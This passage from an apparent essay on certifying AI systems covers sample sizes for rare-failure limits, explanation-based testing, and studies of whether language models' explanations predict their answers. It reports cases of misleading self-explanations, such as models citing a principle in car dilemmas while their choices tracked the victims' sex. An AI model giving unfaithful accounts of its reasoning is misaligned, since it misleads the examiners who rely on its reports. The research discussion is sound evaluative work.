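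In the main experiment, the forecasts were wrong by a factor of about 50 on average (1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale), compared with about 250 for a method that fitted a curve to all the scores. They were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, the kind of error that would lead an examiner to certify a bad system.

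Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one undesired answer when the model answers each new question once, which is close to what the ridiculousness limit controls. Forecasts made from 1,000 questions were off by a factor of about 20 on average. An error of that size in the rate itself could turn a true rate of one in 1,950 into a forecast of one in 100 or one in 39,000. They acknowledge that fitting to ten scores makes the result sensitive to the particular sample, and that the sample may not reach the extreme tail. The forecasts come without uncertainty estimates, and the experiments do not cover users whose questions come from a different distribution.

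The line also can't reveal a separate kind of failure that the sample missed. If a system always fails on one rare type of question and is safe everywhere else, the ten highest scores from ordinary questions contain no information about that failure.

Measuring the probabilities is difficult in itself. For most of their tests, Jones and colleagues used the probability of one fixed answer, which they could compute directly. Real failures can take many forms, and a sample of 500 answers has only about a 5% chance of containing one that occurs once in 10,000. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the sample with importance sampling. They draw answers from a modified copy of the model that fails more often, and weight each one by how likely the original was to produce it. With k answers x₁ to xₖ, the estimate is

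(1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where h is 1 for a bad answer and 0 for a good one, and p and q are the probabilities of that answer under the original model and the copy. If the copy produces a certain bad answer 1,000 times as often as the original does, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is correct on average as long as the copy can produce every answer that the original can.

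On five fairly small open models, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers per question to match estimates from 10,000 ordinary answers. It reduces the number of answers to each question but not the number of questions. Small changes in wording could shift a question's probability by several orders of magnitude, so a measurement for one wording may not hold for another.

Angell and colleagues then used 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded questions to predict the highest probabilities in the other 70%, and the predictions were good. But the set contained 25 rewordings of each of 309 questions, and they split it at random, so almost every question had versions in both parts. The test shows that the method works for new wordings of familiar questions, which are easier to make predictions about than new questions. The method also requires access to the model's weights and relies on an AI judge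 that can make mistakes.

### Savings on the average and on the limit

Sequential tests, stratification and corrected graders all reduce the work needed to estimate an average, as do adaptive tests if their model fits the system. But an examiner using any of these methods still needs at least 5,841 random questions to certify that a system is within the ridiculousness limit. An examiner who certifies systems that show no failures must also certify a system just over the limit if it happens to show none, so the minimum from the zero-failure test applies however the examiner decides when to stop.

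An examiner can get below that number only if he knows more than whether each answer was ridiculous. If he knew that every ridiculous answer fell within a topic that makes up 1% of the domain, 57 clean answers on that topic would be enough. If he knew that near misses followed a straight line into the tail, he could extrapolate from 1,000 questions. Both methods rely on a claim about questions he has not asked, and δ does not cover the risk that the claim is false. Without such a claim, he can cut the cost of human marking for the average to about $4,300, but the limit on ridiculous answers still costs about $58,000 at $10 an answer.

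## How does an explanation stand in for questions that were not asked?

An explanation is one way for the examiner to get the claim he needs about questions he has not asked. Leyton-Brown and Shoham's slogan for this is "an explanation is worth a thousand questions". For example, if a system explains how it multiplied two numbers, and would multiply every other pair the same way, the examiner can work out its answers to the other multiplication questions himself.

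### What counts as an explanation

Leyton-Brown and Shoham need a broader notion of explanation than the common one of giving an event's cause. A student can explain an answer in mathematics by giving the steps of a derivation. Someone who says that John works for Acme Corp can explain this by pointing to Acme's employee database. A system can explain its answer by giving the code it ran or the equation it solved. Each explanation refers to an authoritative procedure that would also answer many other questions. For example, the database covers every question about whether a given person works for Acme.

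The procedure has to be unambiguous, because the examiner must be able to tell what answer it would produce. Text that only sounds like an explanation does not qualify. In the conversation about events A, B and C described earlier, ChatGPT first argued that C started after B because it ended before B. That inference is invalid, since breakfast ends before lunch does but does not start after it. ChatGPT's revised answer only repeated the facts in the question. An examiner could not tell from either reply how ChatGPT would order three other events.

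Leyton-Brown and Shoham also make three assumptions that simplify the mathematics: the examiner knows exactly which questions each procedure covers, no two procedures cover the same question, and all the answers a procedure gives get the same score. They note that the equal-score assumption can be dropped by using more notation. In practice, variation in scores matters. If one entry in 1,000 in a database is absurdly wrong, and the database covers half the domain, its errors alone produce ridiculous answers at a rate of one in 2,000, which is almost the whole limit of one in 1,950.

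### The test with explanations

For each procedure α, let p_α be the probability that a random question falls within it, and let s_α be the score of its answers. Let r_α be 1 if those answers are ridiculous and 0 otherwise. The coverage p is the sum of the p_α, so the remaining questions have total probability 1 − p. The examiner draws n random questions only from this remainder. Let x be the average score on these n questions and z the share of ridiculous answers among them.

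In Leyton-Brown and Shoham's Procedure 5.1, the system passes if both of these hold:

- Σ p_α s_α + (1 − p) · L(x, n, δ) ≥ PG;
- Σ p_α r_α + (1 − p) · U(z, n, δ) ≤ RID.

It fails if either of these holds:

- Σ p_α s_α + (1 − p) · U(x, n, δ/2) < PG;
- Σ p_α r_α + (1 − p) · L(z, n, δ/2) > RID.

Otherwise there is no verdict. The last condition corrects a misprint in the paper, which has s_α instead of r_α in both the procedure and the proof. The printed version would fail any system that gave a good explanation. For example, a correct multiplication program that covers half the domain adds 0.5 × 1 to the sum, far above any reasonable ridiculousness limit.

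Like Theorem 1, Theorem 2 guarantees a correct verdict with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof splits the system's true average into the covered part, Σ p_α s_α, and (1 − p) times its true average on the remainder. The examiner knows the covered part exactly, so it adds no sampling error. The Chernoff bound applies to the remainder as before, and multiplying the bound by 1 − p does not change the probability that it is wrong. The same split works for the rate of ridiculous answers, and the rest of the proof follows that of Theorem 1.

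### How many questions an explanation saves

The factor 1 − p shrinks the uncertainty about the remainder. If n questions from the remainder produce no ridiculous answers, the upper bound on the rate of such answers is about 3/n within the remainder and about (1 − p) · 3/n over the whole domain. The examiner can therefore reach the same bound with 1 − p times as many questions. The margin of error for the average is proportional to 1/√n, so multiplying it by 1 − p lets the examiner reach the same margin with (1 − p)² times as many questions.

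If an explanation covers 90% of the question distribution, the system may give ridiculous answers to the remaining questions at ten times the overall limit, or about one in 195. The zero-failure test then falls from 5,841 questions to 583, and its cost at $10 an answer falls from about $58,000 to $5,800. Each percentage point of coverage saves about 58 questions, so an explanation that covers about 17% of the distribution saves a thousand. The saving has to pay for an expert to check that the procedure is right and work out what it covers. That expense is easy to justify for a multiplication program but hard to justify for a procedure that covers one question in 10,000, which saves less than one test question.

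Leyton-Brown and Shoham illustrate the savings with a domain that is half multiplication and half literature. The system gives its procedure for multiplication and answers 33% of the literature questions correctly. They calculate that each literature question now counts as much as four random questions for estimating the average score, and as much as about two for checking how often the system gives ridiculous answers.

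The explanation accounts for only part of the fourfold reduction. With the same figures, stratification alone cuts 1,000 questions to 496. The explanation then justifies skipping the multiplication half, which leaves 248.

The factor also depends on how well the system answers the remaining questions. Suppose that answers are right or wrong and that the procedure is always right. If s̄ is the system's average on the remainder and s its average on the whole domain, comparing the variances of the two estimates gives a saving of

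s / ((1 − p) · s̄).

With half the domain covered, this is 4 when s̄ is one third, as in the literature example. It falls to 2.25 when s̄ is 0.8 and to 2.05 when s̄ is 0.95. At a coverage of 0.9 and an s̄ of 0.8 it is about 12, while 1/(1 − p)² would be 100. A system that deserves a certificate usually does well on the remaining questions too, so its saving will be much closer to 1/(1 − p) than to the square. (For a system that does very badly on them, the saving can exceed the square.)

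An explanation doesn't save many questions when the examiner is certifying a good system's average. If the system gets 80% of the literature questions right, its overall average is 90%. Certifying it at a passing grade of 70% takes 26 random questions, or 9 literature questions if the examiner accepts the explanation.

The system in the literature example averages 0.665, so it should fail if the passing grade is 0.7. Proving this takes about 1,290 random questions if they come from the whole domain, but only about 350 if they are all about literature. The examiner needs no explanation to use the shorter test. No system can score more than 1 on multiplication, so he can assume a perfect score there and still show that the total is too low. To pass a system with the shorter test, he would have to believe that it does well on the questions he has not asked.

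### What the examiner has to believe

Leyton-Brown and Shoham think that assuming the system will apply its procedure reliably is more optimistic than assuming it used the procedure in the first place. They say they will discuss how to relax the assumption of reliable use, but their final section does not include this discussion.

Strictly, Theorem 2 requires only that a system reliably answer the covered questions as its explanation says. If a system multiplies by some unknown method but always gets the same results as the program it printed, a certificate based on the program is still valid, although the explanation is false as an account of what the system did. If a system actually runs the program once but guesses the next time, the theorem does not apply. Whether the system used the procedure matters only as a reason to expect its future answers to match the explanation.

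Procedure 5.1 cannot detect whether a system fails to comply with its explanation, because the test includes no covered questions. Suppose the explanation covers 90% of the domain, and the system gives ridiculous answers to 1% of the covered questions and to none of the others. Its overall rate of ridiculous answers is 0.9%, nearly 18 times the limit, but the procedure will certify it every time.

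Such a system is plausible. If an examiner had read a successful solution by the version of Claude that rounded 737 buses up to 738, they would have found a sound procedure for the whole class of problems and no sign of trouble with prime numbers.

Leyton-Brown and Shoham also describe a version of the test in which the system may offer explanations during the test. The examiner draws new questions only from the part of the domain not yet covered, and when the system gives a new explanation, he discards the earlier answers that fall under it. This can discard his best evidence. If a system gives an absurd product for 48 × 50 and later presents a correct multiplication program, the rule removes the absurd answer from the sample, even though it shows that the system failed to do what the program does. The examiner should compare every earlier answer with the procedure before discarding it.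 Collecting the explanations first and then drawing a fresh sample is safer still, because the system then can't choose its explanations to suit the answers it has given.

### Checking compliance by sampling

The obvious remedy is to ask some of the covered questions and check whether the answers match the procedure. The calculation below follows from the zero-failure test but is not in Leyton-Brown and Shoham's paper.

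Let the examiner ask m covered questions and n others, and certify the system only if he finds no ridiculous answer in either sample. He has to guard against every system just over the limit, wherever its ridiculous answers lie. If they all lie in the covered part, their rate there is RID/p, and the first sample must be large enough to catch them:

m ≥ ln(1/δ) / (RID/p) = p · ln(1/δ) / RID, approximately.

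If they all lie in the remainder, their rate there is RID/(1 − p), so

n ≥ (1 − p) · ln(1/δ) / RID, approximately.

The two add up to ln(1/δ)/RID, which is the length of the test without an explanation. Spreading the ridiculous answers over both parts gives the same total. The table shows the figures for the limit of one in 1,950 and δ = 0.05.

| Coverage | Questions from the remainder | Covered questions to check compliance | Total |
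|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,841 | 0 | 5,841 |
| 0.5 | 2,920 | 2,920 | 5,840 |
| 0.9 | 583 | 5,257 | 5,840 |
| 0.99 | 57 | 5,782 | 5,839 |

(The totals differ slightly from 5,841 only because the formulas treat the extreme cases separately.) So if the examiner has no other grounds for trusting the explanation, it saves him no questions on the ridiculousness limit. The explanation may still save money, since a computer can compare the covered answers with a program's output and leave only the rest to human judges.

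Checking the average takes fewer questions than checking the ridiculousness limit. If the system follows the procedure on all of 100 random covered questions, the upper bound on its rate of departures is about 3%. At a coverage of 0.5, this could lower its overall average by at most 0.015, even if every departure turned a perfect score into 0. The same 100 questions are nearly useless for checking the ridiculousness limit, because a rate of 0.015 is 29 times too high.

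Checking compliance, however, requires more questions. Suppose the passing grade for the multiplication-and-literature system is 0.6, which is below its average of 0.665. Certifying the system takes 334 random questions without explanations, but only 65 literature questions if the examiner accepts the explanation. If he uses 100 multiplication questions to check compliance, and divides δ equally between the two halves, he needs another 164 literature questions, or 264 in all, which removes most of the saving. An examiner who samples both parts is running a stratified test, and he uses the explanation only to define the strata.

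To keep the full saving, he needs a reason from outside the sample to expect compliance. He might know how the system works, or be able to force it to run the program it gave. He might also rely on how often similar systems have complied in the past, but that is the kind of prior assumption that conservative Bayesian inference requires. A good average record would not be enough, because at a coverage of 0.9, a system that complied on 99.9% of covered questions and was ridiculous on the rest would still exceed the limit.

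### When an explanation covers very little

Research on automated decisions faces the same problem. When a bank's software refuses a loan, the applicant may get an explanation of that decision and may doubt that it is true. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, asked how much data an outsider would need to check such explanations. They define a local explanation as a region around one case and a simple rule that is supposed to match the software's decisions throughout that region. The share of all cases that fall in the region corresponds to coverage, and the share of those cases on which the rule and the software disagree corresponds to non-compliance.

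Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider an auditor who receives random cases, with the decision and explanation for each, and has to estimate how many of the explanations are inaccurate. To judge an explanation, he needs to see other cases in the region it covers. They prove that the number of cases he needs grows roughly as one divided by the smallest coverage. If each region holds a millionth of the cases, he needs on the order of a million cases. An examiner who can write his own questions is better off, because he can aim them at the region an explanation covers. A group of loan applicants can't do this, because they can only pool the decisions they received.

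They also show that an accurate explanation may have to be narrow. In their example, the data lie on three nested spheres, and the software gives one label to the middle sphere and the opposite label to the other two. Suppose someone explains a point on the outer sphere with a ball-shaped region and a flat dividing surface. The explanation either disagrees with the software on at least a sixth of the cases in the region, or covers at most 3^(1−d) of all cases, where d is the number of dimensions. With ten dimensions, that is about one case in 20,000, and such an explanation would save an examiner about a third of one question.

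This theorem applies to explanations made of simple geometric shapes. Other kinds of explanation can be both exact and broad, as a multiplication program is, but arithmetic is unusual in having such programs. If no short procedure describes how a system judges novels, explanations of those judgments must be either inaccurate or narrow.

The examiner also has to know where an explanation applies. In *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) call an explanation an explicitly scoped rule if anyone can easily check whether a given case falls under it. In their running example, a program labels a landscape picture "savannah" and gives the explanation that the picture contains a zebra. The sufficiency of this explanation is the probability that another random picture with a zebra also gets the label "savannah", even if the program would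 give a different explanation for that picture, such as the presence of a baobab tree.

Sufficiency is close to compliance, but it requires the same label each time, whereas a multiplication procedure gives a different answer to each question. Sufficiency, like coverage, depends on the distribution of cases. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that an explanation of how a program recognizes animals might reasonably ignore marsupials in North America but not in Australia. Similarly, an examiner who has measured compliance on one mix of questions can't assume it for users who ask a different mix. Dasgupta and colleagues also prove that nobody can verify explanations by sampling unless the explanations compress, which roughly means that many cases share the same one. If a system gives a new explanation for every answer, an examiner has no cases with the same explanation to compare.

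Explanations can still shorten an audit when the auditor has reason to accept them. *XAudit* (2022) found that the theoretical reduction in queries varies enormously with the explanation method and the kind of model, and is disappointing in the worst case. In experiments, however, every type of explanation significantly reduced the average number of queries. The paper left audits with incorrect explanations, which are the ones a certifier has to worry about, for future research.

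### Learning from explained examples

The idea that one explained example can replace many unexplained ones is older than language models. Most machine learning programs in the early 1980s looked for features that many examples had in common. Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli (1986), in *Explanation-Based Generalization*, described how a program could instead generalize from a single example by proving why it is an example of the concept.

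Their program has to learn when it is safe to stack one object on another. Its example is a red box with a volume of 1 and a density of 0.1 on a blue end table. It also has a domain theory, a set of rules it assumes are true. Under these rules, an object's weight is its volume times its density, an end table weighs 5 unless there is other information, and it is safe to put a lighter object on a heavier one. The program first proves that the box is safe on the table, because the box weighs 0.1 and the table 5. Then it works backwards through the proof to find the most general conditions under which each step still holds. The proof never used the colours, so they don't appear in the resulting rule, which is that any object can safely go on an end table if its volume times its density is less than 5.

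One example is enough because the domain theory already contained the answer. Mitchell and colleagues describe the essential tradeoff this way: the learner gets more from each example but must know the subject beforehand. The rule is also only as accurate as the theory. If a particular end table weighs 1, the program will wrongly approve stacking a box that weighs 3 on it, unless someone enters the table's weight.

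An examiner also needs such knowledge to judge that a multiplication program is correct. Their program's proof about boxes and tables holds for all boxes that meet its conditions. The examiner, however, has a proof about the procedure and wants a conclusion about the system, which may not follow that procedure.

A language model's chain of thought is the series of steps it writes before its answer, and developers often train models on worked examples that include such steps. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) measures how much a learner gains from seeing the steps as well as the answers. The learner tries to imitate an unknown rule that produces one symbol at a time, each from the symbols before it, and the last symbol after T steps is the answer. If the learner sees only answers, the number of examples needed may stay constant as T grows, rise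 in proportion to T, or follow almost any rate in between, depending on the set of possible rules. If the learner sees every step, the number does not depend on T.

That is a large gain for long calculations, but it does not make rare errors easier to rule out. The bound that Hanneke and colleagues prove still grows slightly faster than 1/ε, where ε is the error rate the learner accepts, much as the size of the zero-failure test grows with 1/RID.

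Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, show when steps can reduce this factor too. Take two possible rules, and let a be the probability that they produce both the same steps and the same answer to a random question. The information that separates them is −ln a. Now consider every rule whose answers differ from the true rule's on more than a share ε of questions, and let I be the information for the one that is hardest to tell apart. With a finite set H of possible rules, the learner needs at most

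(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / I

examples to find a rule with an error rate of at most ε.

If the examiner sees only the answers, the smallest possible value of I is −ln(1 − ε). An examiner who already knows the right procedure does not have to search through H, so the term ln |H| disappears, leaving the formula for the zero-failure test. If the examiner also sees the steps, I can be much larger, because two rules that rarely differ in their answers may often differ in their steps. Suppose every system with too many ridiculous answers also makes a visible mistake in its steps on at least 10% of questions. Then I is at least −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, and 29 questions with flawless steps and answers would be enough, instead of 5,841.

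This example depends entirely on the supposition about visible mistakes. It fails for a system that writes perfect steps every time but gives an absurd final answer to one question in 1,900, and the steps of such a system provide no information. Altabaa and colleagues include this possibility as an extreme case, in which the steps are unrelated to the answers and the learner gains nothing from them. At the opposite extreme, the steps for any one question reveal the entire rule, so I is infinite and a single example is enough. Leyton-Brown and Shoham assume this situation when a system supplies its program.

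A system that takes correct steps may still fail on a longer problem. *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (2026) finds that individually plausible steps do not guarantee that a model will reach the right answer, or correct its own errors, when it repeats them many times. A system might therefore follow its multiplication procedure on three-digit numbers but depart from it on six-digit ones.

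All the gains that Altabaa and colleagues prove for exact learning also require that some rule in H produces both the steps and the answers. They show that if some rule in H fits the answers perfectly but none fits the steps, a learner who tries to match both may get no guarantee and would do better to learn from the answers alone.

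## Do AI systems answer as their explanations say?

Leyton-Brown and Shoham assumed that a system would answer the covered questions as its explanation describes. Other researchers have measured how often language models do so.

### Predicting answers from an explanation

Suppose a model answers yes to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. Anyone who believes the explanation will expect the model to answer yes to "Can penguins fly?" as well. If it answers no, it is right about penguins, but its explanation failed to predict its answer. The penguin question is called a counterfactual question because it varies a question the model has already answered, and it is used to test whether the model's explanation predicts its next answer.

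Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, turned this check into a measure for explanations in ordinary language. The idea was older, but earlier studies of such explanations had asked observers to predict the answer to the very question that the model had explained, and an explanation can simply give that answer away. Chen and colleagues instead used new questions and kept only those to which the explanation implied an answer. They calculated two quantities from these questions:

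- precision, the share of the questions on which the model gives the implied answer;
- generality, which is one minus the average similarity between two of the questions.

Precision is close to compliance. Generality is less close to coverage, because it measures how varied the questions are rather than how likely anyone is to ask them. Ten very different questions can score high on generality and still make up a tiny share of a domain.

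GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were tested on two tasks. One, StrategyQA, consists of yes-or-no questions that require several facts. The other was to pick which of two replies people preferred. Language models wrote up to ten counterfactual questions for each explanation. For StrategyQA, three people then judged what answer, if any, the explanation implied for each new question. GPT-4 made these judgments for the other task, where it agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other.

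Precision was between 77% and 84% on StrategyQA and between 85% and 93% on the preference task. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 but still contradicted itself on simple questions. It answered that a bacon sandwich was hard to get in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork, and then that pork belly was not hard to find there. Having a model write its reasoning before the answer made no clear difference to precision, although one would expect the reasoning that produced an answer to predict the next answer better than a justification added afterwards.

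People also rated how plausible the explanations were. When Chen and colleagues compared four explanations for the same question, these ratings had almost no correlation with precision (about 0.02, compared with 0.38 between raters). An examiner who accepts the most convincing of several explanations is therefore no more likely to pick one that the model will follow than if they chose at random.

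Some of the mismatches may come from the judges rather than the model. The judges often disagreed about what an explanation implied. Their agreement was 0.50 on StrategyQA and 0.27 on the preference task, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also used their own background knowledge. If a model's explanation is that omnivores can use chopsticks, people will expect it to answer that pigs can too, but a model that hasn't learned that pigs are omnivores could answer no without contradicting its explanation.

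A precision of 80% also doesn't show how much the explanation helped. Someone who guesses at random gets half the yes-or-no answers right, and someone who has seen the model's first answer may do much better than that, even without an explanation.

### How much the explanation adds

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured that difference in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, testing 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each model read short descriptions of cases, chose between two answers for each, and explained its choice. The questions included whether a patient has heart disease, whether an employee will soon leave, and whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should hit.

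The counterfactual question was usually a real case from the same dataset that differed from the original in at most two features, such as age and blood pressure. The car dilemmas came from a generator instead. Each of the seven datasets had 1,000 pairs of cases, for a total of 7,000. Five language models served as observers, and four of them were also among the 18 being tested. Each observer saw the original case, the decision and the new case, and predicted the decision in the new case, once without the explanation and once with it.

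If A₀ is the observers' accuracy without explanations and A₁ their accuracy with them, the normalized simulatability gain is

(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

The gain is 1 if explanations make every prediction correct, 0 if they don't help, and negative if they make predictions worse. For GPT-5.2, explanations raised prediction accuracy from 72.5% to 82.05%. That is 9.55 points out of a possible 27.5, or a gain of 35%.

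Explanations helped for all 18 models, with gains from 11% for the smallest Qwen model to 37% for a small Gemma model. Mayne and colleagues cite another positive result from the same year, Hong and Roth's *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, which used questions written by a language model in a single domain.

Even with explanations, Mayne and colleagues' observers mispredicted 18% to 30% of the answers, depending on the model. The corresponding range on StrategyQA was 16% to 23%, but Chen and colleagues had discarded questions that the explanation didn't settle, whereas Mayne and colleagues' observers had to guess every time. A wrong guess may therefore mean only that the explanation didn't mention the feature that changed. The 18% to 30% range thus overstates how often models contradict their explanations, though nobody knows by how much.

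For ten of the models, Mayne and colleagues also counted the cases in which all five observers were wrong after reading the explanation. These "highly misleading" explanations made up 5.8% of the total for Gemini 3 Flash and 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model. The label is a little strong, because an explanation counts even if no observer was right without it, so the count includes answers that were simply hard to predict.

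Some explanations were clearly misleading, however. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight ahead and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve, again killing the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained a prediction about someone's income without mentioning race or marital status, but changed its prediction when those details were changed. But across the income cases as a whole, misleading explanations were no more common when race, sex or age changed, though they were more common when education or occupation did. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the relevant facts, and were not hiding a social bias.

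About nine-tenths of the gain remained when a different model did the explaining. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model that came from another family and had made the same decision. Averaged over each family's three best models, the gain was between 30% and 36% with the models' own explanations and between 28% and 33% with the substitutes. The models' own explanations were better in every family, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the difference was small, so most of the gain must come from reasons that any capable model would give for the decision, and these show little about the procedure that the tested system used.

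Another part of the gain came from correcting the observers' tendency to expect a new decision too readily when a detail of the case changed. The three weakest observers made this mistake in 30% to 39% of the cases where the decision stayed the same, and explanations cut the rate to between 15% and 20%. The two strongest observers made it less often, and explanations raised their accuracy by only about five points, compared with 11 or 12 for the others. A skilled human examiner might therefore also benefit less than the headline figures suggest.

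The benefit varied widely by subject, averaging 43% for diabetes diagnoses and 6% for the car dilemmas. With Gemma 3 12B, explanations of the car dilemmas made predictions worse, for a gain of −30%. In tests on one Qwen model, the gain also shrank as the new case differed from the original in more features. That is a bad sign for certification, because an explanation has to predict answers throughout the part of the domain it covers, and most questions there will differ considerably from the one that prompted it.

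A model's stated confidence hardly helps identify when its explanation can be trusted. Observers with explanations predicted 79.4% of answers correctly when models reported high confidence and 78.8% when they reported medium confidence. Reading more of the reasoning did not help either. For the Qwen models, observers predicted answers better from explanations averaging 135 words than from full chains of thought averaging 722.

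Randomness explains some of the remaining errors, because a model that answers the same question differently on different runs can't be predicted perfectly. Mayne and colleagues put the same questions to two models many times. Their results imply that an observer who always predicted the most likely answer would be right about 94% of the time for Qwen3-32B and 97% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual observers were right 81% of the time for both, so most of their mistakes had another cause. But a random departure from an explanation is as bad for a certificate as a systematic one, since the user receives only one of the possible answers.

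### Why a few questions are enough for people

Few of these explanations were procedures in Leyton-Brown and Shoham's sense, because an observer often couldn't tell what answer they implied. A definition is usually more exact. If a student can define a haiku as a poem of three lines with five, seven and five syllables, a teacher will assume he can also recognize and write one.

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain when a teacher may assume this. Take all the strings of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation f assigns 1 to each string that it treats as valid and 0 to the rest, and f* is the correct interpretation. Let F be the set of all interpretations that people actually hold. A keystone is a smallest set of questions S such that

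if f is in F and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

If someone's interpretation belongs to F and they answer the keystone questions correctly, they must therefore have the right interpretation everywhere. The argument works because people misunderstand concepts in only a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get the definition wrong and make the same mistake in every haiku he writes, so one question is enough to reveal the misunderstanding.

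A language model might have an interpretation that no human has. It could then answer every keystone question correctly and still be wrong on other questions. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding. To apply the keystone argument to a model, an examiner has to know that all the model's possible misunderstandings belong to F, and the model's keystone answers can't establish this.

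Random sampling does not require this assumption. Mancoridis and colleagues agree that a score on a random sample predicts the score on other questions from the same distribution. They object to tests that use a few well-chosen questions to draw conclusions about other kinds of tasks. Accepting an explanation in place of further questions is such a test.

To find out how common the problem was, they asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, are all old by 2026 standards. Of the 224 definitions, 94.2% were correct. The models then had to use the concepts by classifying examples, writing new ones that met extra conditions, and editing existing text so that it did or did not fit the concept. For the concepts that a model had defined correctly, the reported failure rates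 were as follows.

| Task | Reported failure rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying examples | 0.55 | about 27.5% |
| Writing new examples | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing examples | 0.40 | 40% |

The columns differ in the first row because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the classification errors. A model that guesses between yes and no is wrong half the time, so doubling gives it a failure rate of 1. This correction is reasonable for estimating how often the model did not know the answer, because about half of its guesses will have been right by luck.

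But the doubled figure is easy to misread. The paper describes the rate as the percentage of questions answered incorrectly, which would mean that models misclassified more than half the examples. Doubling also makes classification look like the hardest of the three tasks, although models made the fewest errors on it. An examiner judging compliance needs the share of answers that depart from the definition, which is about 27.5% for classification.

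Mancoridis and colleagues also did not give people the same tasks. They judged from examples that a person who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes. Some of the correct answers were open to dispute. For instance, a majority vote of three psychologists decided whether the writer of an online post showed "naive cynicism". Writing tasks could also include unrelated demands, such as using the word "gravity" or starting with a word of one syllable, so a model might fail a task even if it understood the concept.

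A teacher who doubts that a student understands a definition might also ask the student to classify a few examples. Mancoridis and colleagues simulated this by requiring a model to give the definition and classify several examples correctly, then checking whether it got ten more right. The extra questions improved the results only modestly. But the test is demanding, since a model that errs at random on 27.5% of questions would get all ten right only 4% of the time.

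They also tested whether the models were consistently wrong about a concept or had no stable interpretation of it. They asked each model to produce either an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate conversation whether what it had produced was an example. Without the doubling, the models disagreed with themselves between about 1.5% of the time (OpenAI's o3-mini) and 32% of the time (GPT-4o). DeepSeek-R1 disagreed with itself only about 2% of the time, yet it failed 39% of the writing tasks and 52% of the editing tasks. A model can therefore answer consistently without following the definition it gave.

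In a further test, models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered the new questions, and graded those answers, along with answers they had deliberately made slightly wrong. The grade differed from the expected one about 31% of the time, or 0.62 after doubling. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model that wrongly rejects its own correct answer has also misunderstood something. But a mismatch can be due to a grading mistake, so the figure is not a lower bound on how often the answers were wrong.

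### Rules stated as programs

A program comes closest to the kind of explanation Leyton-Brown and Shoham had in mind, because anyone can run it to see what answer it gives. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) had models from early 2026 state rules as programs, then tested whether the models could use the same rules in other ways.

The rules came from ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. Beger and colleagues used 400 public puzzles and 50 new ones of their own. For every puzzle they had a generator, which produces new pairs that obey the rule, and a verifier, which computes the correct output for any input. With these they could test five uses of each rule:

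- definition, in which the model writes a Python program that carries out the rule;
- classification, in which it decides whether each of five pairs obeys the rule, and has to get all five right;
- generation, in which it makes a new pair that obeys the rule;
- editing, in which it repairs a pair that breaks the rule;
- inversion, in which it finds an input that would produce a given output.

The five models solved 63% to 89% of the public puzzles in the ordinary way but passed all five tests of the rule on only 21% to 58%, a drop of 25 to 52 percentage points. On the new puzzles, which could not have been in the training data, they solved 17% to 64% in the ordinary way but passed all five tests on 1% to 8%.

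A large drop is unsurprising, because passing all five tests is harder than passing one. Claude Opus 4.6 passed the individual tests on 67% to 91% of the public puzzles. If its successes had been independent, it would have passed all five on about 30% of the puzzles. It passed all five on 38%, so the drop alone doesn't show that the model failed to connect the different uses of a rule.

Beger and colleagues made a fairer comparison on 20 puzzles where GPT-5.4 had passed every test. Five different tests exposed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% for five repetitions of a single test. So varying the test exposed failures somewhat more often for the same number of questions, at least for this model on these few puzzles.

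Beger and colleagues ran GPT-5.4's programs for the same 20 puzzles on up to 10,000 further inputs from the generators, and no program that had passed went on to fail. The zero-failure calculation puts the error rate of a program with 10,000 correct outputs in a row below about one in 3,300, which is below the limit of one in 1,950. The verifier marks the outputs automatically, so such a long test takes almost no effort.

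GPT-5.4's own answers were less dependable than its programs. It had passed all five tests on each of the 20 puzzles, but when Beger and colleagues drew ten new sets of tests for each puzzle, it failed at least one set on 15 of the puzzles. Passing a single set had therefore given too favourable an impression.

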